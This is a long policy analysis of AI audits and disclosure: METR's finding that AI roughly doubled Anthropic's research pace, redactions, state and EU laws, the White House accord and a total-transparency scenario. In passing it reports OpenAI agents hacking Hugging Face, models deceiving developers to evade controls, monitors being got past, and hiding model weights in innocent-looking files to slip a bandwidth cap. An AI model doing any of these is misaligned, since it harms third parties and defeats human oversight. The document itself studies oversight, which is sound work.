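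The figure of 1.4 raises a further doubt. METR suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', or that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress. Understating earlier progress makes later progress look like a bigger acceleration. For example, if models gained 20 points in the past year and appeared to gain 10 a year before that, the pace seems to have doubled. If the earlier gains were really 14 points a year, the pace rose by only about 40%.

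METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Its figure of 80% for AI's share of the speed-up was a guess based on several kinds of evidence. At twice the old pace, Anthropic makes an extra year of progress every year, and AI would account for almost ten months of that. The same share would be about three months at 1.3 times the old pace and 19 months at 3 times.

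Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging their own productivity. Even if it were accurate, the company as a whole might be working only about twice as fast. For example, if half of a project's time goes on work that becomes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for experiments that take as long as before, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast.

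METR found no bottleneck that looked likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

### How much can readers check?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, although METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

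METR told readers that they would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Secrecy does more harm when the evidence is ambiguous, because a second group of experts might read it quite differently. An honest auditor could hardly misread a log of a forbidden training run, so others would have less need to see it.

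A rough calculation shows how much the chance of a false report matters. Suppose a reader initially sees a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it hadn't. METR's report of a doubling should then raise the reader's confidence to about 77%. If METR would wrongly report a doubling 30% of the time, the reader should be only about 53% confident. Publishing the evidence would let outsiders look for mistakes, so readers could assume a lower chance of a false report.

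The public still has some reasons to believe METR. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to yield less for the same effort over time, so the finding went against its expectations. It also reported disagreement within its team, and attributed the estimate of a doubling to most of the project's staff rather than all of them. Anthropic's researchers, who could see everything, did not publicly dispute the main finding.

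Outsiders could not easily have reached the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including the latest internal models raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Readers can redo some of the arithmetic with the published scores, but they can't test the unreleased models to check the scores.

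### Anthropic's defence and the replies to it

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Faster development by rivals would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

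The second reason is real. If the evidence showed which uses of AI had sped up research the most, any competent rival could copy them, and no one could take the information back. This reason is also very convenient for Anthropic, because its shareholders would most want it to protect the evidence that would help other developers most. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the cuts Anthropic would have made if it had no competitors.

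The defence also leaves out the effect of the headline. News that Anthropic has doubled its pace doesn't show rivals how to catch up, but it gives them a new reason to hurry. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion, presumably because the public's interest in knowing it outweighed this risk. The same argument could apply to some of the missing evidence, such as the analysis of bottlenecks, which is relevant to how fast AI might improve next year.

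Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz also wanted fewer redactions, but preferred a redacted report to none. He supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. If legislators kept it secret, they could question the reasoning without revealing it to other developers.

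A company does not have to demand such a broad right to redact. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites sources who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic's position seemed to have softened three days later. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions.

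On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its offices and internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic said it could not veto their findings, could require only narrowly defined redactions, and would let METR question those redactions in public. McCandlish said the acceleration study was separate and had begun much earlier, which may explain why its terms were looser. The new terms have not yet been tested in a comparable case, where the evidence for an important finding would also show how to do research faster. The embedded team cannot examine model architecture, so METR still can't directly confirm what companies told it for the Frontier Risk Report about where their models do their reasoning.

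### What confidential access added to Anthropic's August report

METR's second report of 5 November is a good test of what an auditor adds, because it compares two versions of the same document. In August, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two.

The private version was less definite. Brinsa's summary says that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

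Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong impression. They could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, with plenty of time before the company reached 2. Only someone with both versions could see how close the estimate was to 2, or that Anthropic was unsure whether it was below 2.

The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, reading her METR colleagues' findings alongside the policy, said it looked as though Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

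On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

The admission came five days after METR's reports, but they may not have forced it, because Anthropic had other reasons to reconsider. It had finished training two more internal models between August and October, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. McCandlish had also said on 5 November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its progress, including where it stood in relation to the policy. The filing covered where it stood, but the full analysis does not seem to have appeared by early December.

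METR had noticed a related weakness months earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. It said the argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do the research by itself. METR found something similar in November, when Anthropic's staff said that most of the acceleration came from AI helping people. METR had seen some non-public evidence before reviewing the February report too, but a careful reader of the report could have made the same criticism without it.

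Confidential access let METR see the gap between what Anthropic knew and what it had told the public, and METR could describe that gap without revealing any training methods. The public benefit depended on METR's right to publish. If METR had given the comparison only to Anthropic, the public would still have had only the August wording.

### When does silence mean bad news?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that, under the right conditions, companies with good news will always prove it, so the public should assume the worst about companies that stay silent. Readers might apply this argument to every redaction and conclude that the company has something bad to hide, even when those conditions don't hold.

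Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each company can prove its score for free. If they all stayed silent, the public would assume that each scored 50, the average, so any company with more than 50 would do better by publishing. The public would then know that the silent companies had between 0 and 50 and would assume that each scored 25, so companies with more than 25 would publish too. This would continue, without any law requiring it, until only a company with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

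The argument fails when publishing is costly. If proving its score costs a company the equivalent of 10 points, companies below 20 will stay silent. A company with exactly 20 would be left with 10 after publishing, the same score the public would assume if it stayed silent. If the cost is 40, every company below 80 stays silent, including some with good scores, and the public's best guess about a silent company is 40.

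McCandlish's defence amounts to a claim that disclosure would seriously harm Anthropic. If so, readers can infer little from the extent of its redactions alone. Because this defence makes heavy redaction look justified, companies have a reason to exaggerate how sensitive their information is, so an outside opinion on the redactions is useful.

The argument also requires people to be suspicious enough of withheld information. Studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, which ought to warn audiences that it is bad. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that such releases were associated with 10% to 30% more revenue in American cinemas, apparently because some filmgoers did not infer that. If people make this mistake about films, they will probably make it about redacted reports on AI research.

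People also have to agree on what counts as bad news before they can infer it from a redaction. Faster progress might please Anthropic's investors and alarm people who fear losing control of AI. A company might hide slow progress from investors or fast progress from regulators, so a redaction alone does not reveal whether the hidden evidence shows fast or slow progress.

METR saw the redacted evidence and took it into account, so readers don't have to assume that this evidence contradicts the conclusion. They have more reason to be suspicious of the information that Anthropic also withheld from METR, and of developers that refuse any outside assessment.

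### Making secret evidence easier to trust

The simplest remedy is to say clearly what is missing. The Frontier Risk Report said that, except where noted, companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The November report said the opposite, so readers knew to be more careful. Legislators and future auditors can also use a list of the missing evidence to decide what to ask for.

But a company can leave evidence out without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report contained no redactions that METR had been asked to comment on, although the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. Counting the blacked-out passages would have made the report look more open than it was. A useful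 statement would cover all the evidence that the conclusion depends on, including evidence kept outside the report.

A second auditor could read METR's full report and say whether it would have reached the same conclusion. This would be much quicker than repeating eleven weeks of work, and would help most when the evidence is ambiguous. It would help less when the company's data is misleading. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the data would mislead any auditor, and that with good data each auditor has an independent 10% chance of making a serious mistake. One auditor would then be wrong 19% of the time, and two would both be wrong about 11% of the time. Adding a third would reduce this only to about 10%, because all three depend on the same data.

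The terms of auditors' access would matter as much as the number of auditors. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need its approval to publish. An auditor in that tier could endorse METR's conclusion, but Anthropic could block publication of a disagreement, so readers would learn little from the endorsement. The pool of auditors might also shrink, since one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

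**Delayed release** would let outsiders check METR's reasoning once the details were no longer valuable. METR could publish a hash of the full report now, and Anthropic could agree to release the text after, say, two years. METR would also have a stronger reason to be careful, because its mistakes would eventually become public. Details of the staff polls could be released sooner than records of training efficiency, because the poll details are probably less useful to rivals.

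The delay would be a problem, however, because people need the evidence now to decide how to respond to the speed-up, and in two years Anthropic may be using very different models. Releasing old evidence early would mainly help people judge how far to trust METR's next report.

Anthropic's policy already provides for automatic outside review in some circumstances when the company heavily redacts a risk report. This is a sensible incentive because a company that hides more from the public has to show more to somebody else. Anthropic's trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors, can also request a review. According to Mowshowitz's commentary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not done so for the August report, though Anthropic had arranged some reviews anyway.

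Two loopholes remain. A company that leaves evidence out of the report has less to redact, and so may never trigger the review. Mowshowitz thought well of the 186-page August report, but only by presuming that Anthropic had not silently omitted the worst of the evidence. The company may also redact the reviewer's findings, as it did in November, which leaves the public with a second document it can't fully check. If the reviewer had a guaranteed right to say that these redactions hide something the public needs to know, the public would at least learn that something important was missing.

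American accounting law has a stricter arrangement. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It publishes the failures it finds in individual audits, but at first keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private. They stay private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. Otherwise the board can publish them.

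An AI auditor could treat security and monitoring weaknesses the same way. When a METR researcher got past Anthropic's monitors, for example, publishing the details immediately might have helped someone else do it. A deadline for publication would have given Anthropic time to fix the problem and a reason not to put it off. The company also could not keep a finding private merely because it was embarrassing.

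Twelve months would be too long for AI, though, because Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The accounting board has also sometimes taken much longer than its deadline suggests. It first published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms, Deloitte, in October 2011, more than three years after the inspection report. An AI version might set the deadline at 60 days or the release of the company's next major model, whichever came first.

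Someone would also have to decide whether the company had fixed the problem. The accounting board has legal powers over the firms it inspects, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. And the rule would not have helped with METR's main finding, since a doubled pace of research is not a fault that Anthropic could fix in private before a deadline.

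## What must developers publish, and what do only officials or boards see?

METR could publish its findings about Anthropic because the two had negotiated terms, and Anthropic could have refused METR access. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union set minimum requirements that a developer cannot negotiate away. Of the four, only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit of the company itself, starting in 2028.

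### Four laws compared

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to give the state the names of their main owners and contacts starting in January 2027, and to publish a safety framework and undergo audits starting in January 2028.

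The three states' laws share a basic template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules starting at 10^25 operations. A company can show that it complies with those rules by signing a code of practice or by other means.

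| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get | What a developer may remove | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from using models internally | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | None | $1 million per violation |
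| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report | As in California | As in California, including from the audit report | Every year from 2028 | As in New York |
| EU AI Act and code | A summary of the training data, and summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risks | The full framework and model report, and reports of serious incidents | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | Outside tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

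In the state laws, a safety framework is the developer's own plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The state does not decide how much risk is acceptable but can penalise a developer for breaking its plan, which gives developers a reason to promise little. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires a detailed account of how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's requires an account of how it "approaches" them.

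All three states also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. If hiding a problem were worth $50 million to that company, the fine would deter it as long as the chance of being caught was above one in six. A $3 million state fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught, though the state could fine it for several violations, and the bad publicity might cost more than the fine.

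### What officials see

Developers must send the three states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Internal use is the part of a company's work that is hardest for outsiders to test. But the company writes the summary, and the laws exempt it from public-records requests.

The original RAISE Act would have let New York's attorney general see developers' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final version follows California's law. It requires developers to keep any redacted material for five years but doesn't expressly give the new office overseeing the act a right to read it. The attorney general could presumably demand the material in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation. The office may consider requiring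 further reports or publications, which could restore some of the access the legislature gave up.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to officials, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The definition is narrow, because most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might have qualified only under the category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The EU's code is broader and covers serious cyberattacks involving a model.

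A reporting deadline also has no effect until the company notices the incident. Ten members of Congress wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. They concluded that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

European officials can see the most. Companies that sign the code send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risk. The Commission can also demand documents, appoint independent experts and get access to a model, including its source code. The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, so most of this information would not reach the public.

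### What happens to an audit report

California and New York have no rule for audit reports because they require no audits. When releasing a model, a developer that hired an evaluator anyway must summarise how far the evaluator was involved, but it can keep the evaluator's report to itself.

In Illinois, the process will be:

1. The developer chooses and pays an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result.
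2. The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the company's internal controls, and explains what kind of evidence it reviewed.
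4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.
5. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

Officials can ask to see the report, but again only in redacted form. However, another part of the act exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public-records requests. The legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, but the act does not say how.

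The audit covers the act's entire section on frameworks, which includes the rules on misleading statements and redactions. Read literally, this means the auditor should check whether the developer has misled the public about catastrophic risk and whether its redactions to other documents were necessary. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished, and the act gives the auditor no right to comment on those redactions, which METR was able to do in November. The developer itself must describe and justify them, but only as far as secrecy permits.

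The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak one. Concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The restrictions on note-taking resemble those that evaluators already accept.

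Under the EU code, outside evaluators test the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Their reports go to the AI Office with the company's own report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The company may have to publish a summary of its own report, and evaluators can publish their findings if their contracts let them. These evaluators test models, but nobody outside the Commission has to check whether the company keeps its other promises.

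### Employees who report a violation

Officials who receive only summaries depend on somebody inside the company to tell them when a summary is wrong. California protects employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

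California's law gives whistleblowers strong protection in court. If employees show that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois copied most of the protections but left out this rule. Its act also gives individuals no right to sue, so a dismissed employee would have to use the state's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The EU has extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act. Those rules protect public disclosure in some circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to respond.

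Neither California's nor Illinois's AI law lists outside auditors among the people to whom an employee may safely report. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over conversations with METR, and the laws' reporting provisions would have offered little protection for those conversations. In Illinois, the auditor will have a legal right to see documents, but an engineer who tells the auditor what is missing from them will have to rely on other laws or on the company's permission.

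### The White House accord and its board committees

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord that relies on company directors. It has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
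- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems

An audit report goes to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to publish it or send it to the government. According to the National Law Review, the accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, although Trump called it "morally binding".

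*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the signatories agreed to in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The list includes no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

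The case for the accord is that it could work quickly and would not go out of date. Companies know more about their models than regulators do, and the National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may outlast detailed technical rules. Banks and manufacturers already use similar arrangements. Unlike a reader of a published report, a board committee can demand unredacted documents and question executives, and the full board can replace them. The accord says that governments may eventually turn its steps into law, and companies would by then have had practice following them.

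Directors are a weak substitute for outside readers when safety conflicts with profit, because they answer to shareholders, who may gain from an early release. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so a committee that seriously opposed him might not last long. The accord does not specify what a committee should do if an auditor finds something serious.

Critics have mostly focused on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a company could hire a firm that helped design the controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain business from a rule that favoured accredited firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) also calls for rules for auditors, partly to protect careful firms from being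 undercut. But the National Law Review also criticises the missing definition, and the gap is plain from the accord's text.

### Secret rules for testing American models

The federal government has its own confidential scheme. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency wrote a framework for the reviews. The White House finished the framework by early August and decided not to publish it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but he did not say how the model did.

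More than two dozen organisations from the left and right sent a letter asking for the release of the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). By then, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit, amid allegations that the framework could be a cover for corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On 6 October the framework was still secret, and congressional Democrats were pressing for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

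The government showed the AI review rules to the large companies but largely left open-source developers out of the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this favours the companies that are already ahead. Small developers cannot prepare for a test if they haven't seen its standards.

The White House did not respond when CBS News asked about the secrecy. The best public defence is Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, whose columnist thinks the reviews are mainly meant to warn the government early about what new models can do. That could help with cyberattack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. The columnist also thinks there is little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

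These reasons justify hiding the tests more than hiding the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls on encryption long used published thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish which capabilities trigger a review and how long it may last, but keep the test questions secret. A published threshold might tempt a developer to stop just below it, but participating companies presumably know the threshold already.

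### Britain's institute loses early access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

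Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. It had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it to withhold the model, but had no confirmation. In June the United States had temporarily barred foreigners from using two earlier Anthropic models after finding a way around their safeguards, so Anthropic had good reason to be careful. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access, which suggests Anthropic was not singling out Britain.

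The explanation is clearer for the next releases, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. The White House reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official said "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's Astra before its release that same month, so the policy may concern who tests first rather than whether Britain can test at all. The policy is still only a possible explanation for Mythos 5.1.

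The British institute published its findings about unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5, while the American scheme does not require publication. If testing moves from the British institute to the American agencies, the public may learn less even if the tests are equally good. Other governments would also lose a second opinion from an agency that Washington does not control.

### What the bills in Congress would change

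The most detailed federal proposal on audits is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would license auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one for regular audits. As in Illinois, the auditors would report whether a company was following its framework. They would also assess whether its precautions were adequate and recommend changes.

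The draft would not force a company to follow the auditor's advice. A Trahan aide told Transformer that the version introduced in Congress would require companies to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The audit would then affect what companies do even if nobody outside read it. But whether precautions are adequate is more open to dispute than whether a company skipped a test it had promised to run, so keeping the evidence secret would do more harm when the auditor is judging adequacy.

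The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years. The Illinois requirement to publish an audit report could end before any developer had published one. Supporters think federal licensing would be worth the loss. Opponents include several AI safety groups. Transformer expected the bill to have trouble passing a divided Congress.

Two other proposals would rely more on government. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committees, which De Mooy mentions as a way to add accountability. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a plan from November, would have federal agencies publish a scale of hazards and the safeguards required at each level. It would also put independent examiners inside AI companies.

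That plan is modeled on the supervision of banks and nuclear power plants, but bank regulators keep far more of their findings secret. American bank examiners give each bank a confidential rating, which the bank itself may not disclose, partly because a bad rating could start a run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its inspection reports but withholds security details. If AI examiners followed the banking model, the public would have to rely on the regulator. Under the nuclear model, outsiders could see most of the findings and notice if the regulator failed to act on them.

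### Who could catch a misleading claim?

Anthropic's August report is a useful test of these systems because its public version made the speed-up from AI sound smaller than the private version did.

In California or New York, a reader would have only the public version. State officials would have the company's summary, which might repeat the public wording, so they would probably need an employee to alert them. In Illinois, an auditor could compare the two versions and report that the public one was misleading. The developer might redact the figure as a trade secret, but it would find it hard to claim the same of the auditor's conclusion.

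The European Commission could find the discrepancy if it thought to demand the underlying documents, and could then impose a fine large enough to matter. Under the White House accord, a board committee might learn of the problem if the auditor had looked for it, but nobody would have to correct the public statement. The federal testing scheme examines models before release, so it might never cover what a company says about its own research.

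Readers can check a developer's published summary of a released model by testing the model themselves, and they can report any contradictions. They cannot do this with models that a company uses only internally.

Illinois could strengthen its audit considerably without exposing more secrets. A short amendment could let the auditor state publicly whether the developer's redactions changed the report's meaning, and another could add auditors to the list of people employees can safely speak to.

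## Would publishing nearly all AI research work better than confidential inspection?

Under the laws and accords of 2026, the public gets summaries, while auditors, officials or directors see at least some of the evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, recommends almost the reverse. Unlike the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, this detailed scenario describes what the group thinks should happen rather than what it expects. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a deal called Plan A.

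The deal has two main parts. Both countries limit how fast AI improves, and nearly all AI research becomes public. If a government dislikes something it sees, it can raise the matter with the others and try to get it banned.

### Four options

A supplement to the scenario compares this arrangement, total research transparency, with three alternatives. Each would have to let the United States and China check on each other without relying on trust, protect model weights from hostile states, and leave the public with access to leading AI models.

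| Option | Who sees the research | What leaves the research data centres | Who judges safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, apart from model weights, much of the training data and a few other secrets | Almost anything that somebody asks for, plus weights on their way to the data centres that serve users | Governments, helped by anyone who wants to analyse the evidence |
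| Filtered transparency | Researchers and American and Chinese auditors inside a guarded site | Reports that both sides approve, weights, and the researchers when they go home | The auditors and researchers inside, and the public as far as redactions allow |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside | Weights only | The people inside, whom both governments have to trust |
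| A ban on large-scale AI research | Inspectors see sites and declarations of computing, but there is no new research to see | Nothing new | Nobody, because there are no new models to judge |

The second option can resemble the first or the third, depending on how much the two governments redact. The third has to rule out even written reports, because somebody could hide pieces of a model's weights in the wording. Governments would then know so little about the work that they could hardly overrule the people doing it.

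### The public record and the one-megabyte cap

Under total research transparency, companies would still own their data centres but do all their training and experiments on shared campuses. American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure each company's machines recorded their activity. Finished models would run in separate data centres, which would release only the models' answers.

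The records from the research campuses would go into three databases:

- **A closed database** would hold the model weights, the values a model computes internally as it runs, some of the training data and some of the training settings. No human could look at it directly, including the company's own researchers.
- **An internal database** would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI models write out. People on the campus could read it.
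- **A public database** would hold a copy of everything that entered or left the campus, including researchers' instructions to the machines and outsiders' requests.

Anyone could request material from the internal database, and whatever they received would also go into the public database. Outsiders could rent chips on the campus, experiment on partly trained models, or have an AI read the internal records and write a report. In principle, a university student with enough money could do whatever a researcher at OpenAI could.

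Only about one megabyte of data could leave per second, and people would bid for that capacity in a continuous auction. That rate is plenty for text and code, since a megabyte holds around 300 pages. But a one-terabyte file would take about 12 days, and a ten-terabyte file about 116 days.

The cap therefore delays the theft of a model but doesn't prevent it, since about 31 terabytes could still leave in a year. To take a one-terabyte model using the whole capacity, a thief would have to outbid everyone else for 12 days while a copy of the traffic piled up in public. A more patient thief might hide the weights in innocent-looking files. If 1% of the traffic could carry hidden data, the same model would take more than three years to get out and would probably be obsolete by then. Protection depends on combining the cap with the public record, and on somebody examining what leaves.

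Weights would also have to be sent from the research campuses to the data centres that serve users. That link would need to be much faster, so the cap could not protect it, and both ends would need security against the best intelligence agencies.

### How much would leak?

The project's researchers guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. They call these figures very rough and note that they are not security experts.

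Their guesses depend on what kind of progress AI developers make. A few pages can describe a new architecture, but some improvements come from enormous datasets, which nobody can memorise and which would take a long time to pass through the cap. So a third of the progress might stay secret even if the companies published nearly everything else. Under filtered transparency, secrets would leak mainly through researchers who go home and remember what they worked on. Keeping them on site, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest for their highest security level, makes 14% conceivable.

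Suppose, for example, that the official projects find methods that reduce the computing needed for a given model by a factor of 100. If the percentages apply on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to add up such gains, a covert project would need about 22 times less computing under total transparency, 9 times less under filtered transparency and 2 times less under algorithmic security.

On these figures, filtered transparency is an awkward compromise, because it would lose nearly half of the secrets and still keep much of the evidence from the public. However, the estimates don't account for when the leaks would happen. Publication would give a covert project each method immediately, while a researcher might not be able to pass one on for months. The real difference between the first two options is therefore probably larger than the gap between 67% and 47%.

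### Would more people make better judgements?

The main argument for publication is that governments would make better decisions. Suppose they have to decide whether to allow a new architecture that learns faster but is easier to interpret. If the evidence is confidential, the only experts who know the latest research are employed by the companies that want to use the architecture. Governments could show the evidence to rival companies, which would gladly point out a competitor's recklessness, but they would also dislike strict rules for the whole industry.

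If the evidence were public, academics, nonprofits and courts could examine it too. They could test a company's safety case (its structured argument that a system is safe enough) without asking the company for access. Many more people could also do AI safety research, since most people with the right skills now work outside the leading companies and cannot experiment on the newest models.

Ajeya Cotra, who has described how hard it was for METR to investigate companies through prepared questions, supports publishing nearly all AI research, with reservations. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that total transparency would make it much simpler to work out good rules and enforce them. For example, several companies say they try not to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning. An auditor would need a precise definition of "too much", but if everyone could see the training,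 outside experts and rival researchers could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of the promise.

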